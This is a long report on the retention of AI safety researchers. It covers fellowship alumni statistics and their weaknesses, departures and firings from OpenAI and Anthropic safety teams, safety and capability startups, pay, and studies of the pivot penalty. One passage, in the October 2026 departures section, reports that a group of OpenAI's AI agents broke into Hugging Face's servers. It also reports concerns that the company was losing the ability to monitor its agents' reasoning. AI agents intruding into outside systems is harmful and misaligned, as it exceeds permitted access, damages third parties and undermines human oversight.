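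BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 alignment course. From their application forms and CVs, it estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it looked up all 342 online and sent them a survey, and it concluded that 123 of them, or 36%, were by then working roughly full-time on safety, an increase of 105. The course is much shorter than a fellowship, so it is a poor guide to what fellowships achieve. But unlike the fellowship counts, BlueDot's data include what people were doing beforehand, which allowed it to separate those already in the field from the increase.

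| Count | Date | People counted | What qualified as safety work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS announcement | Autumn 2025 | Graduates before 2025, method not given | AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS, later figure | 2026 | Graduates before 2026, method not given | AI safety or security | 75% |
| MATS alumni survey | 2024 | 72 people, 46% of those asked | Alignment or control, employed or independent | 78% |
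| MATS extension follow-up | December 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | Full-time safety work | 61% |
| MATS alumni survey | Third quarter of 2025 | 106 of 123 people who answered | Working at an AI safety organisation | About 95% |
| Clay's profiles | Summer 2025 | 647 people from nine fellowships, a third to a half of alumni | Clay's judgement of each case | 80% |
| BlueDot course | Early 2024 | All 342 people accepted | Roughly full-time work motivated by AI safety | 36% |

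### How many went into capabilities work

In the 2024 survey, MATS reported that 1.4% of alumni, or one person out of 72, were working on AI capabilities. The figure was originally 7%, and Kidd explained the correction in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. MATS had first listed five people, but two of them had not finished the programme in time to fall within the scope of the analysis. Two more had answered only in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. Including those two would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but Kidd thought this would be misleading because MATS had also left out several other alumni who answered late.

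MATS published the three people's own job descriptions, which show how much the count depends on classification. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which is clearly capabilities work. Another described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which could belong in either category. The third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, which is not capabilities work by the main-aim test. Kidd added that people on company safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control" on the form, though some had also ticked capabilities.

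Some people who go into capabilities work later return to safety. Earlier in 2024, when MATS put the share of its alumni in capabilities work at 3.7%, it mentioned one who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier AI company and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

In 2026 MATS reported a much less favourable figure from its long-term career data, with eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. It did not say how many people the ratio covers or how it defines a capabilities role. If the ratio covers the same people as the 75% and 80% figures, 9–10% of alumni work on capabilities and another 10–16% do something else. Whether eight to one is a good result depends on how much harm each person in capabilities work does.

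The gap between 1.4% and roughly 10% may mean that more alumni moved into capabilities work after 2024. It may also reflect a difference in method. Kidd said in 2024 that MATS was separately tracing where every alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and such a record would include people who ignore surveys. The higher figure deserves more weight, partly because MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

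Clay estimated that 4.5% of his sample, about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may have jobs in policy or operations, and his figure leaves out capabilities work at other companies. His sample also includes many people from governance fellowships, who are less likely to have the skills for pretraining. If all 30 had come from the 218 MATS profiles, the share among MATS alumni would have been 14%, so Clay's estimate is compatible with about 10% for MATS. In the extension follow-up, one of the 18 people had joined a frontier AI company in a technical role outside safety, but one person is too few to estimate a rate from.

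### How far non-response could move a result

People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS published a 46% response rate for its 2024 survey, which 72 people answered, so it had asked about 156 people and about 84 did not answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 were doing alignment work. The table shows what the retention rate among everyone asked would be under different assumptions about the other 84.

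| Share of the 84 non-respondents in alignment work | Retention rate for all 156 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 47% |
| None | 36% |

The top and bottom rows are implausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. A difference as large as 78% against 40% seems possible if many alumni stopped reading messages from MATS when they changed careers, and it would matter a great deal for long-term projections. If the average time since graduation is 1.5 years (an assumption, since the average is not public), 78% retention implies an annual exit rate of 15%, and 57% implies 31%.

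The capabilities figure is even more fragile because it rests on one respondent. If 10% of non-respondents were working on capabilities, the share for the whole group would be about 6%, four times the published figure. In the extension follow-up, the 61% could be anything from 31% to 81%, depending on what the 18 fellows who did not reply were doing.

Using public profiles avoids the need for a reply but creates a similar problem. Clay found 218 people who mentioned MATS, fewer than half of the 446 alumni that MATS reported later that year. One reader suspected that many of the others had left the field and dropped MATS from their profiles because it means little to employers elsewhere. The reader added that senior safety researchers might also remove it to get fewer messages from strangers, but thought this was less common. If only half the people Clay missed work in safety, the rate for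 all nine fellowships would be between 60% and 65% instead of 80%.

A programme can solve the problem of non-response by looking up every graduate, as BlueDot did. MATS may have tried to do the same to get its 80% and 75% figures, in which case non-response would affect them much less than it affects the surveys. Without a published method, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### Recent graduates, and graduates who never entered the field

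A count that includes many recent graduates measures mainly whether people found something to do next. In the 2025 survey, 33 of the 106 people in the analysis were from the cohort that began that summer, and they had hardly had a chance to leave safety work. According to MATS, 75 of that cohort's 98 fellows were going on to a six-month extension.

Clay found that 11.1% of his sample had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS, which suggests that ERA often serves as a step towards other programmes. He doubted that this was efficient. Readers replied that changing careers takes some people three months and others six, so a second fellowship may be the rest of the transition. One wondered whether some fellows go back mainly for the stipend and would prefer a research grant. Someone in a second fellowship is doing safety work when alumni are counted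 but has yet to get a job in the field.

Some graduates never find a post. The three people without paid work in the extension follow-up hadn't left alignment for anything else. MATS attributed such cases partly to a shortage of safety posts, and partly to fellows having no backup plan, struggling to move from a supervised programme to an industry job, or not having enough technical skill or research experience. It also called them a partial failure of its own career support. Before the extension ended, most of the 16 fellows who answered a survey about their plans worried that leading AI companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. At least one was unsure whether doing MATS again was the best realistic option.

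About 20% of MATS's pre-2025 graduates were outside safety, and 17% of the extension fellows who replied were without work five months later. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the groups are different and some of the jobless fellows will have found safety posts since then. But much of the loss may well happen before a graduate's first job. If so, an annual exit rate of 8.5% is too high for graduates who get a safety job, and more paid posts would keep more trained people in the field than higher salaries for those already employed. The career data behind MATS's eight-to-one ratio could show how much of the loss happens that early.

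### What graduates would have done without a fellowship

Fellowships choose applicants who already want to work on AI safety, so a high retention rate does not show that a fellowship caused people to stay. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might otherwise have been doing that winter, and they could choose several answers. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%). Other answers included working at a technology company on something other than alignment (21%), independent alignment research with a mentor (13%), and taking classes (13%).

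Between 24% and 37% of the cohort thought they might have been doing alignment research anyway, depending on how many people gave both research answers. They were guessing about a single winter, and some who would have worked without a mentor might have given up within a year. Even so, MATS should not get credit for everyone in the 80%.

A better comparison would be between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 others. If 75% of those who attended were working in safety three years later, compared with 55% of the waitlisted applicants who did not attend, the 20-percentage-point difference would roughly estimate the effect of attending. This estimate would be somewhat too high if mentors had ranked the most committed applicants first. It would also understate the effect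 of fellowships in general, because some waitlisted applicants will join other fellowships.

The comparison would also help show how many losses the programme caused. Some people now in capabilities jobs would have taken them without any safety training. Others may have been hired because of the research experience and references they got from the fellowship. The eight-to-one ratio includes both groups, although only the second should count against the programme.

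### Whether motivation at selection predicts staying

Training programmes try to choose people who care about reducing AI risk, partly in the hope that they will stay in safety work. MATS uses pay as one filter. Kidd argued that a programme should pay less than a technology internship, even if its technical standard is higher, because giving up salary is a costly signal of someone's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 in 2023, and then to $30 after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept that. The current stipend works out at $40 an hour again, so the filter is slightly weaker than it was at $30.

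In winter 2023–24, mentors also scored each fellow's "value alignment" out of 10. A score of 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The median was 8, and 85% of fellows scored 6 or more. MATS cited these scores in reply to a reader who worried that so many of its fellows wanted to work at frontier AI companies.

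Another reader was not reassured, because many of the mentors worked at those companies and might see nothing wrong with such a career. MATS then compared mentors at frontier AI companies with the other mentors. The company mentors gave an average score of 7.3, and the others gave 8.0. Of the low-scoring fellows, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. MATS thought the company mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to attract less committed fellows. The reader thought the second explanation was much more likely. The two explanations can't be separated using these figures, because each mentor rated different people.

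There is no published evidence that these scores predict who stays. MATS found that applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of fellows, and its *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* examined who later published. Neither outcome is the same as staying in safety work. A fellow who publishes a good paper may be more likely to get a safety job, but also more attractive to a capabilities team.

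Mentors' scores may also be a poor measure of motivation. MATS analysed evaluations from its sixth to ninth cohorts and found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in scores, so a mentor who thought highly of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. If the earlier motivation scores had the same flaw, an 8 for motivation might mostly reflect the quality of the fellow's research.

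The question has become more important as MATS has grown, because its early cohorts may be a poor guide to later ones. One critic claimed that by the end of a recent programme, half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The critic considered the recent fellows better machine learning researchers than the first fellows, but worse contributors to the field. Kidd said the claim about half of fellows was incorrect, but agreed that mentors increasingly choose people for their research ability and care less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. Another participant in that discussion doubted that programmes should select for concern about AI risk, and preferred people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works.

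MATS could test this by checking where the winter 2023–24 fellows work now and comparing those who scored 5 or less with the rest. Only 15% of the cohort scored that low, so MATS could detect a large difference from this cohort alone but would probably miss a moderate one.

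## Departures from company safety teams and moves into startups

Unlike most fellowship graduates, who are early in their careers, the people whose departures newspapers report are usually senior. Their names are public, so readers can often find out whether someone who left a safety team also left safety work. Much of the public record concerns OpenAI, which has closed three safety-related teams since 2024 and placed its remaining safety teams under a research executive.

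### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and the company pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Both men resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

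The best-known count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his statement that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He was a critic of the company and his numbers were approximate, but OpenAI gave no other figures in its reply to the article.

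Losing 14 of 30 people in roughly eight months equals an annual exit rate of 61%, far above the 7–10% found among academics. But that rate counts everyone who left OpenAI, including any who took safety jobs elsewhere. If half of the 14 did so, the annual exit rate from safety work would be 33%, and if all but two did, it would be about 10%. Goldman named ten people who had left, including Leike and Sutskever. At least four of the ten went to Anthropic: Leike, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo also said that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so some of the team's research continued after it closed.

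OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had created 16 months earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

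OpenAI described its Mission Alignment team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, a reading its name encourages, and a Gizmodo timeline describes it similarly. But on OpenAI's description it was mainly a communications team, so its closure is weak evidence that the company reduced its alignment research. No staff left OpenAI when the team closed. Achiam left that July, after nearly nine years, and AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, says he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major company.

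Johannes Heidecke's exit later in July 2026 affected more people. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run its safety systems group since 2024. OpenAI moved the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay a product. The merger also makes jobs harder to classify, because the organisation chart no longer shows outsiders where safety work ends.

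Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) places these exits alongside a wider change of executives before the company's expected stock market listing. One source described that change as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The source may have meant the commercial executives, but some departures around the time of a safety crisis are unrelated to safety.

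### The October 2026 departures

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

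OpenAI denied this. Its research leaders said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that an investigation had found all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the remedies that most discussions of retention focus on, such as higher pay or a better mentor, would not have kept these three people at OpenAI.

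David Robinson resigned in the same month. He had led the writing of 12 safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and spent three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that he was in the safety systems group for only the last two years, so he had probably moved into safety from another part of OpenAI. Robinson blamed a culture of optimism in which staff expect to solve problems as they come up, and he wanted AI companies to have the layered protections of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back releases when it needs to slow down.

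### Resignations at Anthropic

Anthropic had fewer public resignations until 2026. That February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team working on safeguards against misuse, published a farewell letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for guardrails at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs the week he resigned.

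Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted much more attention, and many people took it for the loss of a safety researcher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) calls him a capabilities researcher, who worked at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic for only four months. By the main-aim test he left capabilities work, and safety has gained someone if he now campaigns on AI risk.

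The same applies to Shaya Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic around the end of August 2026. He had joined in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research for "computer use", in which a model operates a computer much as a person would, and later led a research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains that he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thought the belief that Anthropic was more responsible than its rivals had made it too easy to justify compromises that kept it at the frontier.

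Zarkesh also says that few people leave Anthropic. This is plausible, but it would be unsurprising if few had left so far, because most employees joined recently. The company had about 5,300 employees when it filed for its stock market listing, up from about 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. At least four in five had therefore joined within about two years. Many would have had shares they could not yet sell, as the company only went public in November 2026. Exits may rise once employees can sell their shares.

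Reporters would probably miss most ordinary departures from Anthropic's safety staff. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff there in early 2026, a figure Anthropic considered too low. If 10% left each year, that would be about 12 people, and newspapers might name one or two. A year in which the press named only Sharma could therefore have had an exit rate of 1% or 10%. Kokotajlo's count of people who left OpenAI also includes several whom no article named.

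### Where the leavers went

The table sorts people who left safety or safety-related jobs, mostly at OpenAI, by the six destinations. It lists each person's first lasting move made public after they left, and omits Coxon and Zarkesh because they worked on capabilities.

| Destination | Person | Job left | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside frontier AI companies | Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021 |
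| | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Planned to work on safe AI outside a major company |
| Safety work inside frontier AI companies | Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | Alignment research at Anthropic, from May 2024 |
| | Andrea Vallone | Led safety research on mental health, OpenAI | Alignment team at Anthropic, from January 2026 |
| Capabilities work | Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI, from July 2024 |
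| A startup | Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 |
| | Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
| | John Schulman | Alignment lead, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, after about six months at Anthropic |
| Government or policy | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress |
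| | Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| | Geoffrey Irving | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a post he has since left |
| Outside AI | Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | Hoped to study poetry |
| | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI, fired in 2024 | Started an investment fund |

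No next employer is on record for Heidecke, Agarwal, Bakalar, Robinson or the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. Of the 13 people in the table, seven moved to safety or policy work and two left AI. Only one went straight to capabilities work, though the three who joined startups could also be doing it.

These proportions can't be used as a retention rate, because people were included in the table for being well known. A well-known safety researcher can raise money for a new institute or choose between employers, while a junior engineer on the same team may have to take whatever job is open, including a product role at the same company. Even so, the table shows that not every resignation from a safety team is a loss to safety. Leike's departure was a serious loss to OpenAI, but he continued the same line of research at a competitor within weeks.

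Schulman's career shows how quickly a classification can become outdated. He co-founded OpenAI, helped create ChatGPT and became the company's alignment lead. When he moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In February 2025 he left for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. A count at the end of 2024 would have listed him as doing safety work at a frontier AI company, but three months later he was at a startup that trains AI models.

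### Transfers inside a company

Madry's move is the only one in the table within the same company, but transfers of this kind may be common. Madry ran Preparedness, the team OpenAI set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head of the team, had stepped down. He went to work on healthcare uses of AI at OpenAI. The press noticed both moves because OpenAI had publicised the team.

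An ordinary team member who makes the same move keeps the same employer and possibly the same job title. The move would not appear on LinkedIn, and an alumni count based on employer could list her as a safety researcher for years. Someone who keeps the title but spends more and more of the week on product deadlines is even harder to identify. Companies could measure this from their records of which team each person belongs to and when that changed, but none of the leading three has published those records.

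Researchers also move into safety work. Sutskever had spent most of his career making neural networks more capable before he took on Superalignment. Others leave for public advocacy. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objecting loudly inside a company, and sometimes quitting and speaking out, is useful work in its own right, because companies fear losing the staff they need. Coxon's case offers some support. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after his post, and two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of it.

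Hubinger and Marks could add weight to Coxon's warning because they still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which is more striking from the person leading its alignment science than from a former colleague. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also describes researchers influencing a company from inside. After researchers at OpenAI openly criticised a pro-AI political group, Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. If a safety team's most outspoken members leave, they may criticise the company from outside, but the team may lose this influence.

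### Moves from nonprofits and government into the companies

Frontier AI companies also recruit from the organisations meant to do independent safety research. Hubinger came to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for over two decades. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic later that year to help shape the character of its models. Of the researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, Balesni had come from Apollo Research and Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute.

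These moves lower the retention rate only if company safety jobs don't count as retention. Either way, mentoring is lost if the person who moves was supervising others. Nonprofits already report too few senior researchers to mentor new graduates, and a company that hires one of these senior researchers may remove several training places. However, Karnofsky and Carlsmith were not supervising technical fellows, and companies supply many mentors to MATS. OpenAI also started a fellowship for outside safety researchers in April 2026.

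The companies' reputations for safety help them recruit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that many of its recruits had joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks new employees to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says rivals become much more interested in it after a few candidates do. His account is hard to check because he is describing his own recruiting method. If he is right, a safety researcher's choice of employer can change how a company behaves before she has done any research at her new job.

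### Reasons for leaving

The most common public complaint is a loss of trust in the employer. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's summary of the interviews, they had known about the dangers of AI when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost confidence in the companies' leaders. Employees described managers who listened carefully, promised change and then did little. Other reasons for leaving included opposition to military work and a belief that research on unemployment would be better done outside the companies.

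Kokotajlo gave a similar account in 2024. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it, and said communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks. What convinced him to leave was the removal of three safety-minded board members in November 2023, after the board had briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman. He did not regret joining and said he had learned useful things there.

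Some people leave without a grievance. Achiam told colleagues that no single incident had prompted his decision. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and to study the industry as a whole. Schulman stressed that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and said he was leaving for personal reasons related to the work he wanted to do.

If people leave mainly because they distrust one company, alignment research keeps most of the benefit of their training, because they tend to look for another way to do the same work. But public explanations for leaving are a biased sample. Someone who moves to a pretraining team for more money or more interesting problems usually has no reason to write an open letter, unlike someone who resigns on principle. Legal agreements have distorted the record in the other direction by discouraging criticism. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign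 a promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking what he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

### Pay

Most documented pay figures are for extreme cases. Competition for researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, but Curi notes that these went to the most elite researchers. They are weak evidence of what a fellowship graduate gives up by choosing alignment. No public dataset compares offers to the same person for a safety job and a capabilities job.

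Safety jobs inside the companies can pay very well too. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. MATS pays its fellows a stipend of $40 an hour, which would come to about $83,000 if it lasted all year, and gives them free housing and meals. Comparing a very senior post with a training place exaggerates the difference for any one person. But it suggests that the largest pay gap may be between nonprofits and companies, and that a researcher who wants more money can often get it without leaving safety work.

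Shares may matter more than salary to people deciding whether to stay. An employee who believes her company is dangerous may still wait a year for her next batch of shares to vest, and waiting becomes more tempting as the company's value rises. Some people who left have tried to show that money does not drive them. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November 2026 to donate his equity. Such a pledge is a good sign of one person's motives, but it is not evidence about colleagues who stayed for their shares.

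### Startups that do safety research

Some startups keep researchers in alignment and create jobs for others. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, co-founded Apollo Research in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have had Apollo test models for deception before release. Another MATS alumnus, Jesse Hoogland, co-founded Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities and habits form during training.

These founders did more for the field than someone who stayed in a job. If training programmes produce many more graduates than there are posts, creating ten posts may keep more people in safety than slightly improving the retention rate. The new organisations still need funding. Those that rely on donors compete with other nonprofits for grants, and those that sell testing services depend for income on the companies they test. Balesni's move from Apollo to OpenAI also shows that larger companies can hire from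 safety startups.

### Startups whose products serve both purposes

Goodfire, founded in 2024, builds interpretability tools. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. An engineer who can see which internal features lead a model to an answer could use that to remove a deceptive behavior or to make the model better at a commercial task. Elicit, which grew out of alignment research at Ought, automates literature reviews, and better ones would likewise help a safety team and a pretraining team equally.

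Who buys such a company's product, and why, is a better guide to its effect than the founder's intention. If most customers use an interpretability tool to find faults before release, its staff are probably still doing safety work by the main-aim test. The staff are closer to capabilities work if customers buy the tool because it raises their models' scores, even if all the staff came from an alignment fellowship. Customer lists and contracts are usually private, so an outside researcher compiling alumni counts has little evidence for classifying these staff.

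Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, is the clearest example of the problem. Its founders said in 2024 that they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company has since published almost nothing about how it does this. Under the main-aim test, building a superintelligence is capabilities work. But some jobs at the company may be pure alignment research, so it would be wrong to count everyone there as lost.

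### Startups that aim at capability

Thinking Machines is easier to classify, because it trains AI models and sells a service for customising them. Murati has warned that AI governance is falling behind AI capabilities, as The Next Web notes, but her concern does not change the work most of her staff do. The company gained two former heads of safety or alignment work at OpenAI, Weng and Schulman. If they mainly build models at Thinking Machines, they are among the most senior losses from alignment research on record.

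Mechanize caused a more heated dispute. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI trends. Their stated goal was to automate all work in the economy. The company builds simulated workplaces in which an AI agent attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and an automatic test scores the result. AI companies can use the scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to behave more as it did in its successful attempts. Within months, Mechanize was offering software engineers $500,000 a year to build these workplaces.

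Critics accused the founders of turning a public-interest project to private use. Donors who worried about AI risk had helped fund Epoch's research, expecting it to help society prepare. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said the launch seemed to confirm that the research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said he respected what the founders had done at Epoch but thought automating most labour would be a great loss for most people.

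Besiroglu answered that full automation would produce enormous abundance and raise living standards. In a later essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, the founders argued that economic pressure makes full automation inevitable, so the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to do it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Mechanize will cause automation that would otherwise never happen, but it does not answer the critics' main worry, which is speed. If automation will come anyway, Mechanize can affect only its timing, and the critics want more time to make AI safe first.

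Mechanize is a doubtful example of losing trained alignment researchers. Its three founders came from Epoch, which forecasts and measures AI progress, and they were not mainly trying to make models pursue what their users intend. They also disagreed openly with much of the safety community about how dangerous fast progress would be. Better pay at Epoch would probably not have kept them, because they thought speeding up automation was good for the world. To avoid a similar outcome, a funder would have had to ask about those views before paying for the work, and might then have turned away some of the best forecasters in the field.

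## Studies of how far research experience carries over to new problems

Much of what alignment researchers learn can stop being useful even if they stay in the field. The models they studied go out of use, and colleagues may abandon a method they spent two years mastering. How much stays useful depends on what they learned. Some of it is general research skill, such as designing a fair test and noticing when a result is a fluke. Some is knowledge of the field's problems, such as why a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere, and which remedies people have already tried. Some is technique, which is skill with particular tools or models, such as getting one kind of analysis to run on one company's system.

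Suppose general skill makes up 40% of a researcher's value, knowledge of problems 30% and technique 30%, and that they lose 5%, 15% and 50% of their value each year. The carry-over after t years is then:

0.4 × 0.95^t + 0.3 × 0.85^t + 0.3 × 0.5^t

After three years, about 56% of the original value remains, with 34 percentage points from general skill, 18 from knowledge of problems and 4 from technique. After ten years, 30% remains, and four-fifths of that is general skill. All the inputs to this calculation are invented, and the table shows how the results change with different inputs.

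| Assumption changed | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 30% |
| Technique loses 25% a year | 65% | 32% |
| Knowledge of problems loses 30% a year | 48% | 25% |
| General skill loses 10% a year | 51% | 20% |
| General skill is 20% of the value and technique 50% | 42% | 18% |
| General skill is 60% of the value and technique 10% | 71% | 42% |

The three-year figure depends most on the weights. Moving 20 points from general skill to technique lowers it by 15 points, a larger drop than doubling any one loss rate would cause. The weights must also differ between people, since an engineer who knows one company's code has more to lose than a theorist. If 8.5% of a group also leave safety work each year, the group keeps 43% of its original value after three years.

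The formula doesn't account for what people learn in the meantime. It assumes a steady decline, although a method can lose most of its value within months of a bad result. It also doesn't account for AI systems possibly taking over research tasks, which could make a skill unnecessary even while it still works.

### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how scientists and inventors fare when they change subject. They scored each paper's pivot by comparing the journals it cited with those its authors had cited in earlier work, where 0 meant the same mix of journals and 1 meant no overlap. Papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for papers with the largest pivots. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had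 grown over five decades.

People may change subject because their old work was going badly, which would produce a similar pattern without any loss of skill. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed or pulled scientists into new areas, and still found a penalty. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, praised the data but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) also suggests other explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and the timing of rewards. If the rewards of a new subject take years to arrive, early citations will make the move look worse than it was.

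The penalty measures carry-over only indirectly, because it compares research far from a scientist's earlier work with research close to it. A funder would also want to compare experienced researchers who are new to a field with beginners. A biologist who moves into alignment may write less influential papers than she did in biology and still be far more useful than a recent graduate.

Some of the penalty is also unrelated to lost experience. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD outside their original discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions even before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. This fits what hiring managers told MATS about relying on recommendations from people they trust. However,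 the admissions committees' doubts had some basis, since applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

Established scientists seem to be moving further from their earlier work than they did a few years ago. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that their average pivot, a measure of this distance, rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while junior authors' pivots stayed about the same. Language models may have made unfamiliar subjects easier to enter. The increase was uneven across countries, though, and a larger pivot doesn't mean the resulting work was good.

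### Returns to experience in technical jobs

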